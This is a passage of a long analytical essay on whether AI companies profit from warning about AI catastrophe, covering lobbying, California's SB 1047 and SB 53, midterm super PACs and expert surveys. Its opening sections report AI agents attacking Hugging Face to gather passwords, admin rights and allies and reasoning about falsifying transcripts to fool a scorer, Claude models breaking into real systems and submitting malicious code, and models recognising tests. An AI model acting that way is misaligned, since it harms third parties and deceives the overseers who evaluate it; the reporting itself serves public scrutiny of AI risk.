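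This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they collected passwords, administrator rights and allies because these could help them get a passing score. But a passing score was roughly what their training had rewarded. When they reasoned about falsifying transcripts, they wrote about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. Someone who thinks AI is only a tool can call this a badly designed test of a badly trained tool. That may be right, but Yudkowsky and Soares never claimed an AI needs malice to be dangerous.

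Cotra, giving her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a "major warning shot" that might be the last one people get. There is good evidence that it was a major warning shot, but the suggestion that it might be the last is a guess.

OpenAI had a lot of control over the investigation. It chose the dates and could redact anything that wasn't already public. The agreed questions left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the break-ins to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that often made mistakes. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. They wrote that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions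 about the text. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) drew attention to what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

Most of these conditions would tend to make the report milder. A believer in the tool claim could object that OpenAI benefits from a story about how powerful its models are. But Hugging Face had no obvious reason to advertise OpenAI, and it reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

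Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth while preparing material for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. These cases are weaker evidence of bad aims than the Hugging Face attack, because Claude had false information about where it was.

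A mistake of that kind doesn't explain what happened in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), says nobody came to harm. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

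### Low risk, for now

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the chance of catastrophe from the company's own models. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic says that its models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, and that the faults it knows about are unlikely to do much harm. It thinks its models are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed fault that affects everything they do. If they do have one, it thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also admits that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, in which case good behavior in a test would be weaker evidence of safety.

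Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

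If METR is right, the main protection will weaken as the models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up AI research. Faster research would leave less time before the models become capable enough to be dangerous. METR had much more access to Anthropic's data than before, and it again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

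Nobody has a reliable way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and says it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on a safety test is safe or has only learned to pass such tests. This also makes it hard to show that the risk is high.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its building also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review, though it redacted nothing. These are good reasons to want other reviewers as well, but we can't tell from them which way METR's opinion leans, because friendship with Anthropic's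 staff would favor a gentle review and shared fears an alarming one.

### Alexander's reply to the tool claim

In an October 2026 essay, Alexander called the tool claim "clearly false", arguing that experts with no stake in the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders held these views before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first, he relies on a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the risk of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI at 10 percent or more. Seventy-two percent of the whole group wanted safety research to have higher priority.

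Alexander doesn't give the response rate. An earlier survey in the same series, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15 percent. At that rate, if half of those who answer are worried, the share among everyone invited could range from 7.5 to 92.5 percent. The extremes are very unlikely, but worried people may be more willing to fill in a survey about AI, so the "over half" figure is less reliable than it seems.

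The answers also depended on the wording. Respondents to the earlier survey were asked different versions of the question, and between 38 and 51 percent gave a chance of at least 10 percent, depending on the version. The figure was highest for the version about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, and respondents were probably giving rough impressions. "Disempowerment" could also include rule by a dictator with an obedient AI, so some worried respondents may have had power concentration in mind.

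A smaller survey allows a more direct comparison between academics and industry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and got 111 answers, a response rate of 10 percent. He asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the averages for each group:

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
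|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, as Alexander would expect, although only about 18 people from industry took part. Safety researchers were far more worried than either group, and most of them had come through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Of all respondents, 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43 percent thought the risks were overstated, so some evidently believed both.

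Field also found that the least worried people knew least about the theory of AI safety. About 63 percent of the sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. He takes this as a reason to explain the ideas better. But people who already fear AI are more likely to read about it, so we can't tell from the survey whether learning the theory makes people worry.

Alexander is less careful with individuals. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years before he resigned. He mentions in parentheses that Yann LeCun, who shared their Turing Award and isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. That invites readers to discount LeCun's view because of his interests, though Alexander objects when others do the same to Amodei. Some people who disagree with Alexander don't have AI companies. The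 psychologist Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks "doomerism may be counterproductive".

Even so, Alexander's first reason refutes the strongest version of the tool claim, that companies invented the fear, because too many people who own no shares in those companies share it. The companies could still exploit a fear that others sincerely hold.

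His second reason rests partly on the record of Amodei's views since 2013. He also cites a New Yorker story about Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to executives that AI laboratories might form a coalition to prevent an arms race, and eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Altman also voiced his fears early, writing in a February 2015 blog post, ten months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

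Someone can sincerely fear AI at first and still act out of self-interest later. Altman's fear became a reason to start a company. He told Musk in a 2015 email that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. People who fear AI and conclude that nobody should build it don't end up running AI companies, so we should expect those who do run them to have believed early on that the danger was real and that they were the right people to handle it. The second belief is flattering and profitable for them, and nobody has tested it.

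Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes up this problem in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that worried employees should quit and tell the world why. Alexander opposes it. He wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies race ahead, use their lead to make powerful AI safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin thinks this differs in tone, but hardly in practice, from an openly domineering plan to build powerful AI first. Alexander may still be right that the plan is the best of several bad options. But it requires the public to trust whichever company is leading, and the people running it can sincerely fear AI and still be unsafe to trust with that much power.

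His third reason, that the plots would be foolish, has some force. A company that tells people its product might kill them invites lawmakers to restrict it and customers to avoid it. Companies also don't behave as if every frightening story helps them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress about Claude's break-ins and blamed "the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from that explanation, but a company trying to advertise its AI as dangerous would be unlikely to offer it at all.

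This is the weakest of Alexander's three reasons. Companies do foolish things, and a warning can please investors even if it puts off customers. The argument also works only against a deliberate plot, not against Kayser-Bril's milder suspicion that executives simply noticed what worked.

### When a motive matters

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that institutions should filter out attacks on a messenger's motives unless the attacks bear on whether the advice is credible. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The evening before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold would stop the rubber seals from working. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the seven astronauts died the next day.

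Rubber stiffens in the cold, and that would have been true even if the engineers had said so in the hope of a promotion. At a hearing that February, the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated the effect by putting a piece of the seal material in ice water. Once people can check the evidence, they no longer need to ask why anyone presented it.

Outsiders often can't check the evidence about AI's dangers, because Anthropic decides which examples to remove from its public reports and OpenAI decides which dates investigators may study. So the companies' motives still matter. Motives also matter when a speaker proposes a remedy, because someone can be right that AI is dangerous and still recommend the rules that best suit their company.

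Price adds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. He thinks AI that could kill everyone should meet a standard at least as strict as the one for airlines, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He therefore calls a 2023 *Nature* editorial little short of reckless for dismissing such fears as convenient for technology firms.

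This is a good argument for investigating the danger, but it doesn't show which remedy to choose. By the same reasoning, people should also take Thiel's fear of a world tyranny seriously.

### How much a warning should change your mind

A company's motive can weaken its warning without making it worthless, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that loss of control is a serious danger, and then an AI company warns about it. You think a company would give this warning 80 percent of the time if the danger were real, and 60 percent of the time even if it weren't, because warnings also bring publicity.

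Imagine 1,000 worlds like ours. The danger is real in 100 of them, and the company gives its warning in 80 of those. It also gives the warning in 540 of the 900 worlds without the danger. You would therefore hear the warning in 620 worlds, and the danger is real in 80 of them, so hearing it raises your belief in the danger from 10 percent to about 13 percent.

Suppose instead that a researcher gives up a fortune to resign in protest. You think this has a 5 percent chance of happening if the danger is real and a 1 percent chance if it isn't. It happens in 5 of the 100 dangerous worlds and 9 of the 900 safe ones, so your belief rises to 5 in 14, or about 36 percent. The resignation is much less likely than the company's warning in either case, but it is better evidence because it is five times as likely if the danger is real, while the warning is only a third more likely.

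The strength of this evidence depends largely on how much Coxon gave up by resigning. Karpf predicted that Coxon would have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. If people lose little by quitting, they will do it more often without good reason. If the chance of that is 3 percent rather than 1 percent, the same resignation raises the probability only from 10 percent to about 16 percent.

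It also matters how many people could have resigned. Suppose the 5 percent and 1 percent apply separately to each of 100 researchers. The chance that at least one resigns would then be 99 percent if the danger were real and 63 percent if it weren't, so hearing that somebody resigned would raise your belief in the danger only to about 15 percent. The people who stayed are evidence too, although some may have stayed because they thought they could do more good inside. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports on one who gave that estimate but kept his job.

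Another mistake is to count each worried person as separate evidence. If a second researcher resigned for entirely independent reasons, with the same odds as the first, your belief would rise from 36 percent to about 74. But if the second is a close friend of the first, and had a 50 percent chance of following the first in resigning whether or not the danger was real, the second resignation is not new evidence and your belief should stay at 36 percent.

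Real cases fall in between. Many of the people who warn about AI know one another, so a hundred of them may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent witnesses. The same goes for investors who reassure one another that AI is safe. OpenAI could do more for public confidence by letting people outside both groups read the agents' 70,000 messages.

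## Who has gained from the warnings

Lobbying papers, bills and campaign filings since 2022 allow a fair test of whether AI companies have sought strict rules that keep out rivals or fought rules on present harms. However, the companies that issued the warnings often wanted different things.

### OpenAI in Brussels

In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke licenses. Later that month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the European Union's AI Act, a threat he soon withdrew. In June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) presented documents showing that the company had been asking European officials for looser rules since 2022.

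The draft Act placed its heaviest duties, such as human oversight and traceability, on "high-risk" systems. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told the European Commission they were worried that general-purpose models would fall into this group by default. That September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. In the paper, OpenAI opposed an amendment covering AI that produces text or images people might mistake for human work, and asked for exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

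OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave makers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have been decisive.

The high-risk rules applied according to a system's use, regardless of its developer's size. Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to a risky use, and Perrigo points out that these are often smaller than the companies that build general models. Under that plan, the strictest duties would fall on a small firm selling hiring software built on GPT-3 rather than on OpenAI. So looser rules, like strict ones, can favor large companies.

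The episode fits the suspicion that AI companies resist rules on present harms, since many people fear biased decisions in hiring and education. But OpenAI argued that its precautions were already good enough, rather than using fear to get its way, and it sent its paper eight months before Altman signed the statement on extinction. A spokesperson said officials had asked for the paper and that the company had since spoken publicly about how the technology was advancing. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but objected when lawmakers tried to make them a legal minimum.

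### SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, tried to make precautions against AI catastrophe legally binding through a bill, SB 1047. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described a June version that covered only models costing more than $100 million in computing power to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. This version would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

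Most of the companies whose leaders had signed the extinction statement did not support this bill. OpenAI and Google opposed it, as did Meta, while Musk's xAI supported it, according to Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Musk called his endorsement a "tough call".

Anthropic's position was less clear. Fortune (2024) reported that the company helped secure amendments that let the state punish a developer only if its model harmed the public, then declined to explicitly support or oppose the amended bill. Astral Codex Ten counted it as an eventual supporter. Both accounts are understandable, because Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but that it wasn't certain.

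About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). If the bill was a plot by large AI companies, it is strange that most of them opposed it and that their own workers had to speak up for it.

The $100 million threshold exempted nearly all small developers, but more than 130 startup founders still signed a letter with the startup incubator Y Combinator warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech" (Local News Matters quotes it alongside objections from Meta and Google). Their worry had some basis, because a new company with no revenue but rich investors could spend $100 million on training, and startups that build on Meta's open models would suffer if Meta stopped releasing them because of the legal risk.

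Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He thus gave the feature that protected small developers from the law as a reason for rejecting it. His stated reason may not have been his real one, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) noted that several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill.

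### SB 53

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which would require large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks but would not dictate what those plans contained. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) strengthened the bill, adding outside audits and a revenue threshold meant to spare startups. By September legislators had weakened it to satisfy opponents.

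| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53 after July 2025 amendments | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces the full rules | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with very large models and over $100 million in revenue | Developers with very large models and over $500 million in revenue |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2030 | None |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
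| Largest fine | 10% of development cost excluding labor, or 30% for a repeat | $10 million | $1 million |

The September version also let developers keep their risk assessments for internal models out of public view, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A smaller company that trained a very large model would have to publish only a short report on it. Technology trade groups still opposed the bill or demanded further changes.

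Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after legislators amended it. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that the company and other leading developers already followed, and approved of the exemptions for startups. Amodei had disliked the rigid tests in SB 1047. He told KQED that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

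OpenAI wanted less state regulation. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Newsom that August, asked California to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks in place of its own requirements. In a public post, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation and asked readers to imagine the Space Race under state-by-state rules for transistors. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also argued that smaller companies shouldn't carry burdens meant for larger ones. A year later, a critic named Kimura used much the same argument against OpenAI, telling Fortune that the cost of extra safety requirements could become a "moat" around companies like it.

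Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, making California the first state to regulate developers of frontier AI directly, according to Latham & Watkins (2025). Neither startups nor Anthropic have much to fear from the law. By August 2026, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, and at that rate eight minutes of revenue would cover the maximum fine.

Anthropic may still have gained something from SB 53. A law requiring what a company already does costs that company almost nothing, while a rival that has neglected safety must spend money to catch up. But any advantage would be over other very large companies, such as Meta or xAI. Sacks and Ng's accusation was about startups and open models, and SB 53 is poor evidence for it.

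### The money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs have fought over AI regulation since August 2025. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light rules and a single national law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it launched with about $100 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife were among the other large donors.

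Public First, its rival, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). In July, Anthropic announced a second gift of $20 million to the nonprofit, bringing its total to $40 million. Anthropic (2026) said Public First Action could not use this money to influence elections. That restriction limits campaign spending less than it seems to, because a group that receives money for education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell who gave the rest of its money.

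*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker, lists $65 million that two Meta committees had not yet spent and only $1.9 million that the company had spent.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this race.

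Neither network's spending achieved much in the general election. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost. The networks spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the cycle, but Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rep. Ted Lieu's office reprinted a July analysis which found that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 chosen candidates had already won their primaries, but that count doesn't show how many needed the help. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the cryptocurrency industry using easy wins to pad its record in the same way. Altman said in October that AI money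 in politics was clearly not working.

The two networks want different things, so it is hard to say what "the industry" wants. Many of the largest known donations came from investors who think fear of AI is exaggerated, and those donations supported looser rules. Anthropic's money supports stricter ones. The company wants governments to be able to check its safety claims, fine it and block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. Citation Needed, White's tracker of political spending, notes that critics suspect these policies would benefit Anthropic's business.

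That suspicion is easiest to defend for two other policies in the same announcement, tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and measures against "distillation", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Both would hold back Chinese competitors, and measures against distillation could also affect a small American company that trained a model on Claude's answers. Anthropic justifies both policies as protecting the lead of democracies over authoritarian governments, which they may well do, but they would also protect Anthropic's sales.

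### One national rule, or none

Leading the Future supports a "national regulatory framework", which according to NOTUS is a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt at a ban failed in Congress that December. Trump then signed an executive order directing his administration to challenge state AI laws in court. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes how Leading the Future opposed state rules in the 2026 campaign and tried to punish politicians who pushed them.

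A company that asks for national rules may want more regulation or less, because a federal law could be stricter than any state's. But the ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025 would have loosened the rules for every developer, because Congress had no comparable federal safety law ready to replace them. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban as too blunt, although the company also says it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones.

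In this dispute, supporters of override mostly talked about China, innovation and startups, though some also said that safety advocates were exaggerating the danger. Any gain they made came from persuading people to worry less.

### Influence without a plot

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) uses interviews with 17 AI policy experts to examine how AI companies shape American policy. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems lawmakers discuss, and 13 mentioned ordinary advocacy. Ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, for example through funding.

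The experts mainly feared that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. The last fear is close to the diversion argument. But the experts worried more about too little regulation than about strict rules that crush startups, nearly the reverse of what Ng and Sacks fear. Seventeen interviews can show what informed people suspect and how they think influence works, but not how often it changed a law.

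Companies can shape rules without frightening anyone because they know more than the officials who write the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance seek expertise from the dominant companies, which have an interest in the answer. If OpenAI's account of its 2022 paper is right, this happened in Brussels when officials asked how to handle models like GPT-3 and OpenAI, which made GPT-3, answered. A regulator could reduce this dependence by hiring its own experts.

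### Amodei's defence

In August 2026 Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in a long post on X. The investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that Amodei imagined Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, a host of the podcast, repeated his older accusation on the same program.

Amodei replied that some people in Silicon Valley think all regulation leads to capture, while many people elsewhere think it restrains corporate power. He called both views too simple, because the effect depends on what a rule requires. According to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a reprinted Fortune newsletter, he said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". He pointed to exemptions based on revenue or on spending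 to train models.

The California record supports him on the exemptions, but less so on slowing frontier companies, since SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic was already doing. The proposals of July 2026 would be a real burden if they became law, but a company risks little by proposing strict rules that the president opposes. Anthropic could give better evidence of its sincerity by supporting a bill that would burden it heavily and had a good chance of passing.

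Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", with long queues of models waiting for approval while China raced ahead. The newsletter's author replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety rules, although big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. That comparison is fair for SB 53, but requiring a license before each model's release would be a bigger obstacle.

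Amodei also conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running models takes so much computing power, a point neither side usually mentions. He said open models only partly solve this, since they need computers too. If he is right, a few companies could dominate AI even without safety laws, so critics can't assume that regulation or fear caused the concentration they see.

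### Did warnings build the companies?

People who warned about AI may have helped its makers by accident. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that they spent two decades telling ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and would be enormously powerful, and that some of those people set out to build it.

His evidence is mostly about personal connections. Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met the company's founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, was a major donor to the same movement. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a 2015 conference of the Future of Life Institute, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. From 2015 to 2022, the leaders of AI laboratories were welcome to recruit at conferences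 of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he raised this danger with two leaders of the movement, who both accepted that their campaign might speed up AI but didn't seem much interested in the question.

This is probably the best case that someone profited from the warnings, and it doesn't depend on anyone having lied. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gained money, staff and a sense of mission from a belief they shared. It is hard to say how much faster AI developed as a result. Researchers showed in 2012 that neural networks could beat older methods at recognizing images, and Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017. Without the warnings, Google might have built much the same thing a few years later. Landau-Taylor also doubts that superintelligence is coming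 soon, so he can't treat the investors' enthusiasm as proof that the warnings were right.

He also predicts that if activists convince the American government that AI is vital to humanity's future, the government will develop it for military purposes instead of stopping it. The Pentagon's fight to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions fits the prediction about military use. But the Pentagon wanted Claude because it was useful, and Trump plainly had not accepted the warnings.

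### What the companies got

The prediction that companies would resist exemptions for small developers was largely wrong. Both California bills spared most small developers, and the AI company that did most to support SB 53 praised its exemption. OpenAI, whose leader had warned of extinction and asked for licensing, lobbied against SB 1047 and for less state regulation. Someone who believes that companies spread fear to create barriers to competition has to explain why OpenAI opposed such barriers. Chip controls and measures against distillation are better examples of policies defended on safety grounds that would hurt competitors, though those competitors are largely Chinese.

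The diversion argument fits OpenAI better. The company resisted European rules on present harms, warned of extinction and then opposed a binding law on catastrophic risks. But that pattern also fits a company that dislikes all regulation. The diversion argument also requires that talk of extinction weakened the rules on present harms. The lobbying that changed the European rules began before the extinction statement, and the networks' records cover spending on candidates, so neither is evidence of that effect.

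Whether warnings of danger are good advertising remains an open question. Investors in Anthropic's share sale may have been paying for its fast-growing revenue, whatever they thought of its warnings. Fear has also hurt the industry. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, and Baker blames warnings like Amodei's for part of that hostility, but Amodei thinks people distrust AI companies mainly because the companies haven't delivered the benefits they promised. Anthropic's shares now trade daily, so researchers can test the advertising claim against the share price.

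Even if a company clearly gained from a warning, that would not show it gave the warning for that reason. An executive who truly fears a rogue AI has as much reason to endorse SB 53 as one who wants to hinder a careless rival. The two would choose differently only if a rule would badly hurt their own companies, and Congress has not yet confronted them with such a rule.

### Governments stopped warning and kept reaching for control

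If governments wanted to use fear of AI to gain power, we would expect them to spread it. Some did in late 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety and both Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. Since then the American government has done almost the opposite.

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also made the tool claim, advising governments to ask who benefits when a large established company requests safety rules. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that for far too long people had used national security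 as a cover for censorship and regulation.

Britain's institute changed less than its new name suggests, and it went on testing whether models act against instructions. The American government's attitude changed more. Trump rejected the slowdown that company leaders asked for in September 2026, although he could have had public support for taking more control. In a poll published that October, about 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

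Yet the same government has tried to control some uses of AI and some research. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarized in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*). Each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet. The companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had told the government first, were withholding their methods and had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

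The danger was real. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and affected codes now in use, though it saw no immediate threat, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it would benefit from being among the few who know about a weakness. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The government made a request rather than giving an order, and it may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't judge them while the details remain secret.

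China went further on 16 October, when its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover running a restricted model abroad but not foreigners' use of it through a website or app. It would exempt technology that is already public, and the ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

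The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse, so a warning about AI plays some part in this case. Rivalry with the United States, which has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, probably matters more. The American and Chinese governments could each claim more control on grounds of national security alone, whether or not the public feared extinction.

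## Whether worry about one danger crowds out another

The diversion argument depends on the claim that concern about one danger lowers concern about another, and lobbying records can't show whether that happens. People usually state the claim loosely. A testable version is that warnings of catastrophe leave present harms with less of some resource, such as public concern, news coverage, research money or lawmakers' time, than they would otherwise have had.

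These resources are not all limited in the same way. A legislature has a limited number of sitting days, so a new subject has to displace another, though that may be farm policy rather than AI bias. A foundation can increase its total spending on AI. Concern has no obvious limit. Psychologists call the idea that people can only worry so much the "finite pool of worry". Matthew Sisco and colleagues used the Covid pandemic to test this idea, and found that the pandemic drew attention away from climate change but did not make people worry less about it.

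Warnings of extinction crowd out present harms only if those harms get less attention than they would otherwise have had. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in one year, 40 of them on present harms, and 300 the next year, 90 of them on present harms. The share falls from 40 to 30 percent, while the number more than doubles. Neither figure is enough to tell whether the warnings crowded anything out, because nobody knows how many stories on present harms the paper would have run without them.

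### The complaint in *Nature*

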